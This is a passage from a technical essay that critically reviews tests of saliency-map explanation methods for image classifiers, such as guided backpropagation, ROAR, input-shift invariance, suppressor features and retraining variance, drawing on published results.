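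*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) separates the map from the calculation that produces it. It treats the backward pass as a set of paths from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures how much these probabilities change. On ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, they changed sharply as soon as the first layer was randomised. But after complete randomisation, the maps from one LRP method had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring signs. A method can therefore use the weights throughout and still produce similar maps after they are randomised. The paper still counts this as a failure of the map, which seems right, since the map is all that most users see.

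### When a failure is decisive

Suppose two networks share every layer except the last, and one classifies a photograph as a horse while the other classifies it as a dog. If a method gives exactly the same map for both, nobody can tell from the map which network answered "horse". This conclusion doesn't depend on a similarity measure or on how many objects are in the photograph.

Guided backpropagation comes close to this case, since Sixt and colleagues found no change in its map when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. If the picture contains only one object, that could explain why the maps from before and after randomisation both highlight it, but not why the details within it also stay the same.

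Similarity after complete randomisation is less conclusive. If a photograph shows only a bird, both a trained and a random network may respond mainly to the bird. The similarity is evidence against the method only if we have a separate reason to expect different maps and the measure can detect the difference. Measures and human judgement can also conflict, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out about the original tests.

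Passing the test is weaker evidence than an exact failure, because random noise passes too. The espresso and baboon pairs are a stricter test because the map must highlight the correct picture as well as change. Guided backpropagation passed it in the published examples. Randomising only the last layer of that fine-tuned network would help to show why. If the guided map still highlighted only the espresso, the earlier layers would be responsible for the correct result, and we would still learn little from the map about how the network turned its features into a class.

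## Other tests: removed pixels, shifted inputs and retrained models

Researchers have also tested saliency maps without randomising weights. They have removed the highlighted pixels, re-encoded the images, built data in which they knew which inputs were noise, and trained the same network many times. Guided backpropagation does badly on some of these tests but passes one that gradient-times-input fails.

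### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map ranks pixels correctly, removing the highest-ranked ones should make the classifier less accurate. But a photograph with many pixels replaced by a flat colour is unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall sharply whichever pixels are removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. Most of the first drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the pictures rather than from lost information.

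Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), includes this second step. For each saliency method, they made maps for all the training and test images and replaced the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each modified dataset and averaged their test accuracy. Accuracy should fall more steeply when the maps are better.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The features were removed in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which wrongly suggested that the order was good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

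On ImageNet, the retrained networks had these accuracies (%):

| Pixels removed | Random choice | Edge detector | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65 | 72.89 | 72.94 | 72.29 |
| 30% | 71.02 | 71.94 | 72.22 | 71.91 |
| 50% | 69.13 | 71.61 | 70.97 | 71.18 |
| 70% | 67.06 | 70.56 | 70.72 | 71.48 |
| 90% | 63.53 | 65.94 | 66.75 | 70.38 |

Removing random pixels lowered accuracy more than removing the pixels that either method ranked highest, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random removal when 10% of pixels were removed. This exception appears in Hooker and colleagues' figures for ImageNet and both of their other datasets (photographs of birds and of food), although they write that guided backpropagation did worse at every fraction.

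Oddly, accuracy in the guided backpropagation column hardly falls as more pixels are removed. On the bird photographs, it was even higher with 90% of the pixels removed (59.76%) than with 10% removed (58.47%). The signs of the scores probably explain this. Removing the top 90% leaves the lowest-scoring tenth, which in a guided map are the most negative pixels. These probably lie along the same edges as the most positive ones, since the first-layer filters have weights of both signs.

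Two further results fit this explanation. Hooker and colleagues ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. When they kept only the 10% of pixels with the highest guided backpropagation scores, ImageNet accuracy was 71.03%, compared with 67.63% for the plain gradient and 63.60% for random pixels. The top tenth and the bottom tenth of a guided map therefore each hold enough of the photograph for an accuracy of about 70%. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, which treats positive and negative values alike, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did slightly better than random removal.

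If pixels are ranked by signed scores, ROAR is therefore evidence against both methods, and stronger evidence against guided backpropagation when most of the image has been removed. With squared scores, it shows only that neither method is much better than chance at finding all the informative pixels. Guided backpropagation is good at finding enough pixels to make the object recognisable, as a sketch of the photograph would.

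*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with similar results. Accuracy did not drop for guided backpropagation or integrated gradients until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

### Objections to ROAR

ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the one that the maps explain. For the earlier network that recognised cars by a white square in the corner, a perfect map would highlight the square. But a new network trained without the square could learn to recognise the cars themselves. Its accuracy might stay high, and ROAR would then give the correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the networks and the related problem of redundancy, where a second feature carries the same information as the one removed. They argue that a sharp drop in accuracy is still good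 evidence for a map, which seems right, but the absence of a drop is harder to interpret.

The main later objection to ROAR is that its results depend on the shape of the deleted regions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting 90% of each picture in CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. The retrained network's accuracy was 61.95% when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 5.33% when they formed a single random rectangle. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is an excellent saliency map, although it contains no information about any network.

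They then blurred real saliency maps before running the test. A blur uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Blurring still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets for ROAR, and in 78 of 81 for ROAD, a variant designed to keep the shape of the removed regions from revealing the class. Without blurring, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

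Song and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation. The bias toward blocky maps such as Grad-CAM's should put its thin lines at a disadvantage, but the bias does not explain why guided backpropagation did worse than randomly chosen pixels, which are about as far from a solid block as a mask can be.

The objection matters more for a much stronger result in the original study. Hooker and colleagues made 15 guided maps from noisy copies of each image, squared them and averaged them. Removing the top 90% of pixels then cut ImageNet accuracy to 15.53%, compared with 63.53% for random removal. They noticed that this tended to remove whole objects. The averaged maps may be better at finding the object, or removing their top pixels may simply leave more contiguous holes, and ROAR alone cannot show which explanation is right.

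### Shifting every input by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, changed the images in a way that makes no difference to the network's answers. They took MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. To compensate, they adjusted the constants in the first layer. If a unit has weights $w$ and constant $b$, and the shift is $m$, the new constant is

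$$b' = b - w^T m, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad w^T(x + m) + b' = w^T x + b$$

Every unit in the first layer then has the same value as before, and so do the units in later layers. For example, a unit with weights (2, 1) and a constant of 0 has the value 2 for the pixels (1, 0). After the shift, the pixels are (0, −1) and the constant is 3, so the value is 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. The gradient is (2, 1) in both cases, but the gradient multiplied by the input changes from (2, 0) to (0, −1).

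Kindermans and colleagues argue that because the two networks do the same thing with each digit, their saliency maps should be the same. They call this requirement input invariance.

| Method | Map after subtracting 1 from every pixel |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Same |
| Guided backpropagation | Same |
| Integrated gradients, black reference image | Same |
| Integrated gradients, reference image of zeros | Different |
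| Gradient-times-input | Different |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Different |

With a black reference, integrated gradients produced the same map after a uniform shift because the reference shifted with the image. The map changed when the shift varied across the image. Adding a checkerboard pattern to every digit and cancelling it in the first layer made the pattern appear in the maps. A specially designed shift made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation for a digit.

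Guided backpropagation uses the weights and the record of which ReLUs were active, and the shift changes neither. This is true for any fixed pattern, so shifting the inputs by a checkerboard or a picture of a cat would not make it appear in a guided map. The test therefore doesn't count against guided backpropagation or the plain gradient.

The shifted-input test is also less damaging to the other methods than it looks. Gradient-times-input measures each pixel relative to zero, which means black in one encoding and white in the other. If attributions are meant to depend on the reference, it is reasonable for them to differ between the two encodings. The danger is that users may not know which reference they have chosen.

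Guided backpropagation maps stay the same when the input encoding changes but the network treats every picture as before. This is desirable, but the shift test is easy to pass, since even a blank map would pass it. The maps also stay nearly the same after the last layer is randomised, which is undesirable because a map should change when the network starts to treat the picture differently.

Kindermans and colleagues mention a stricter requirement, implementation invariance, under which two networks that give the same output for every input should have the same map, even if their weights and layers differ. The plain gradient meets this requirement because it depends only on the function the network computes, but guided backpropagation does not, as a simple example with noise shows.

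### Pixels that only cancel noise

Suppose an image has two pixels. The first contains a signal plus noise, and the second contains only the same noise:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

A linear model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second pixel from the first, so the correct weights are (1, −1). With a signal of 3 and noise of 5, the pixels are (8, 5) and the output is 8 − 5 = 3. The gradient equals the weights, so it gives both pixels the same importance, although the second contains only noise.

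Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, used this example to criticise several methods. A linear model has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation and DeconvNet give the same map as the plain gradient. The example also shows that the noise can determine the weights. If the second pixel held twice the noise, the correct weights would be (1, −0.5), although the signal would still be in the same place.

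Their alternative, PatternNet, estimates where the signal is from the data. For a linear model with output $y$, it uses the pattern

$$a = \frac{\text{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $y$ equals the signal. The first pixel varies one for one with the signal, and the second is unrelated to it, so the pattern is (1, 0). For deep networks, PatternNet runs a backward pass with such patterns in place of the weights.

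Kindermans and colleagues examined the units of a VGG-16 to find out whether the problem affects real networks. They estimated the signal in each unit's input, subtracted it, and checked how well the remainder predicted the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict the output poorly. The directions given by the weights worked to some extent in the first layer, but in higher layers they were not much better than random directions. The learned patterns did considerably better. This suggests that trained networks use many of their weights to cancel noise.

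Whether the gradient is wrong here depends on the question it is used to answer. Raising only the second pixel by 1 lowers the output by 1, as the gradient predicts. If the noise rises by 1, both pixels rise and the output stays at 3. The gradient describes how the model responds to a change in one pixel, but does not identify which pixels contain evidence for the answer.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues draw this distinction for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They compared two versions, one that breaks the correlations between features and one that preserves them. The first was much more effective for advising loan applicants on how to lower a bank model's estimate of their risk, because only the features in the model affect that estimate. The second identified more of the genes that truly affected a simulated drug response.

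Respecting correlations does not fully solve the problem. If the signal and noise in the two-pixel example come from the same normal distribution with mean zero, the second version gives the first pixel a score of 3.5 and the second pixel −0.5. The second pixel's score is small but not zero, because knowing the noise still improves the estimate of the signal.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) think the problem is serious for anyone who uses maps to check a model. They call noise-cancelling features suppressors. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who saw a high score for age might wrongly conclude that the model treated age as a sign of the disease. In photographs, lighting or weather could be suppressors.

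They also point out that tests based on removing features cannot detect the misunderstanding. In the two-pixel example, replacing the second pixel with its average of 0 changes the output from 3 to 8. The pixel therefore looks important, and a map that highlights it looks faithful, which it is in the sense that it reflects what the model used.

Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. *cc-Shapley* (2026) shows why checking features one at a time is not enough. Two features, such as two pixels, can each be unrelated to a label and still determine it together, so scoring them separately would miss both. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-pixel example and reports that the difficulty extends to common explanation methods.

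For guided backpropagation, there is a further complication. Two small networks can both recover the signal from the example:

$$S_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad S_B = \text{ReLU}(x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

As long as the signal and the noise are positive, both networks output the signal, and the plain gradient is (1, −1) for both. The guided map is (1, −1) for the first network but (1, 0) for the second, where the guided rule blocks the negative backward signal at the second ReLU. The second map matches PatternNet's answer only because of how the network is wired, since the guided rule uses no information about what is signal and what is noise. The noise example counts against both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation as guides to where the evidence is, but the difference between the two networks counts against guided backpropagation alone.

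### Retraining from another random start

Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different weights even if they are equally accurate. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten classes of ImageNet photographs and compared their plain gradients for the same images. The copies' accuracies ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%.

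Their measure divides the size of the average map $\mu$ by the size of the variation $\sigma$ around it, both over all pixels:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert_2}{\lVert \sigma \rVert_2}$$

If a single pixel has a derivative of 3 in one network and −1 in another, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation is 0.5. The plain gradients had an average ratio of 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the mean. In some photographs, such as one of a golf ball, the region that one network's map highlighted hardly overlapped with the average map.

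The starting weights cause only part of the variation. When Woerl and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed and varied only the rest of the training, the ratio rose from 0.694 to 0.830, still below 1. Gradients were noisier in deeper networks and cleaner in wider ones. Other methods helped somewhat. For ResNet-18, integrated gradients had a ratio of 0.695, and Grad-CAM at the top layer reached 2.363.

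This is a strong argument against using one network's gradient to learn about the subject of the photographs. A researcher who wants to know which features of a tissue sample predict a disease could get a different answer from each training run. Averaging the maps of 50 networks would multiply the ratio by about seven.

This result is a much weaker argument against the plain gradient as a description of one network. Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and when they do, faithful maps should differ. Woerl and colleagues make the same point, stressing that their results do not make any method bad. They did not check whether the differences between the maps matched differences in behaviour, for example by covering the golf ball and comparing how far each network's logit fell.

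They did not test guided backpropagation either. If its maps are largely filtered copies of the photograph, they should vary less between training runs. That stability would not help someone who wants to know how one network differs from another.

### Whether the maps help people find faults

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trace many of these disputes to a habit of judging explanations by whether they look right. A vivid picture makes people feel they understand, whether or not it is accurate, and a researcher who selects examples by eye can easily choose those that confirm a hunch. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a visualisation the more intuitive it feels, compare it with a baseline such as an edge detector, use measurements instead of visual inspection, and test whether it helps people.

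Above all, critics want claims that an experiment could refute. "The guided map shows why the network answered horse" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that covering the 5% of pixels with the highest guided scores lowers the logit for "horse" more than covering the same number of pixels chosen by an edge detector. That would test whether the map adds anything to the outlines in the photograph. Another would be that covering the high-scoring pixels lowers the logit for "horse" more than the logit for "dog", which would test whether the map explains the class.

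Part of their case against saliency maps needs updating, because they repeat the early claim that many maps stayed nearly identical after complete randomisation. Their point about users does not depend on that claim. They cite a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about pictures. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, the maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images.

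More recently, in an April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI systems. People's trust in a system's decisions also did not match how well it performed. In one experiment, people tended to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. These studies cover explanations in general, so they are only indirect evidence about guided backpropagation. The most direct evidence is still the experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues, in which workers who saw guided backpropagation maps could not tell which of two objects the map was meant to explain.

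*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output, and linear means that the map of a sum of two models is the sum of their maps. For any such method, two models can have the same scores for an image but respond completely differently when a feature changes. Without further assumptions about the model, users therefore cannot do better than guessing at tasks such as finding spurious features. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient or guided backpropagation, because their scores do not generally add up to the change in output.

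Even faithful maps should be compared with simpler ways of finding faults. A developer could, for example, collect the test images that the network gets wrong and look for what they have in common. Maps also cover only features in the images someone has chosen to inspect, so they give little warning about unfamiliar ones. A fair trial would give two groups of developers the same images and outputs, give only one group the maps, and count how many planted faults each group found.

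The source tag on the horse photographs is a good reason to expect saliency maps to do better sometimes in such a trial. The classifier classified those photographs correctly, so a list of its errors would not have included them.
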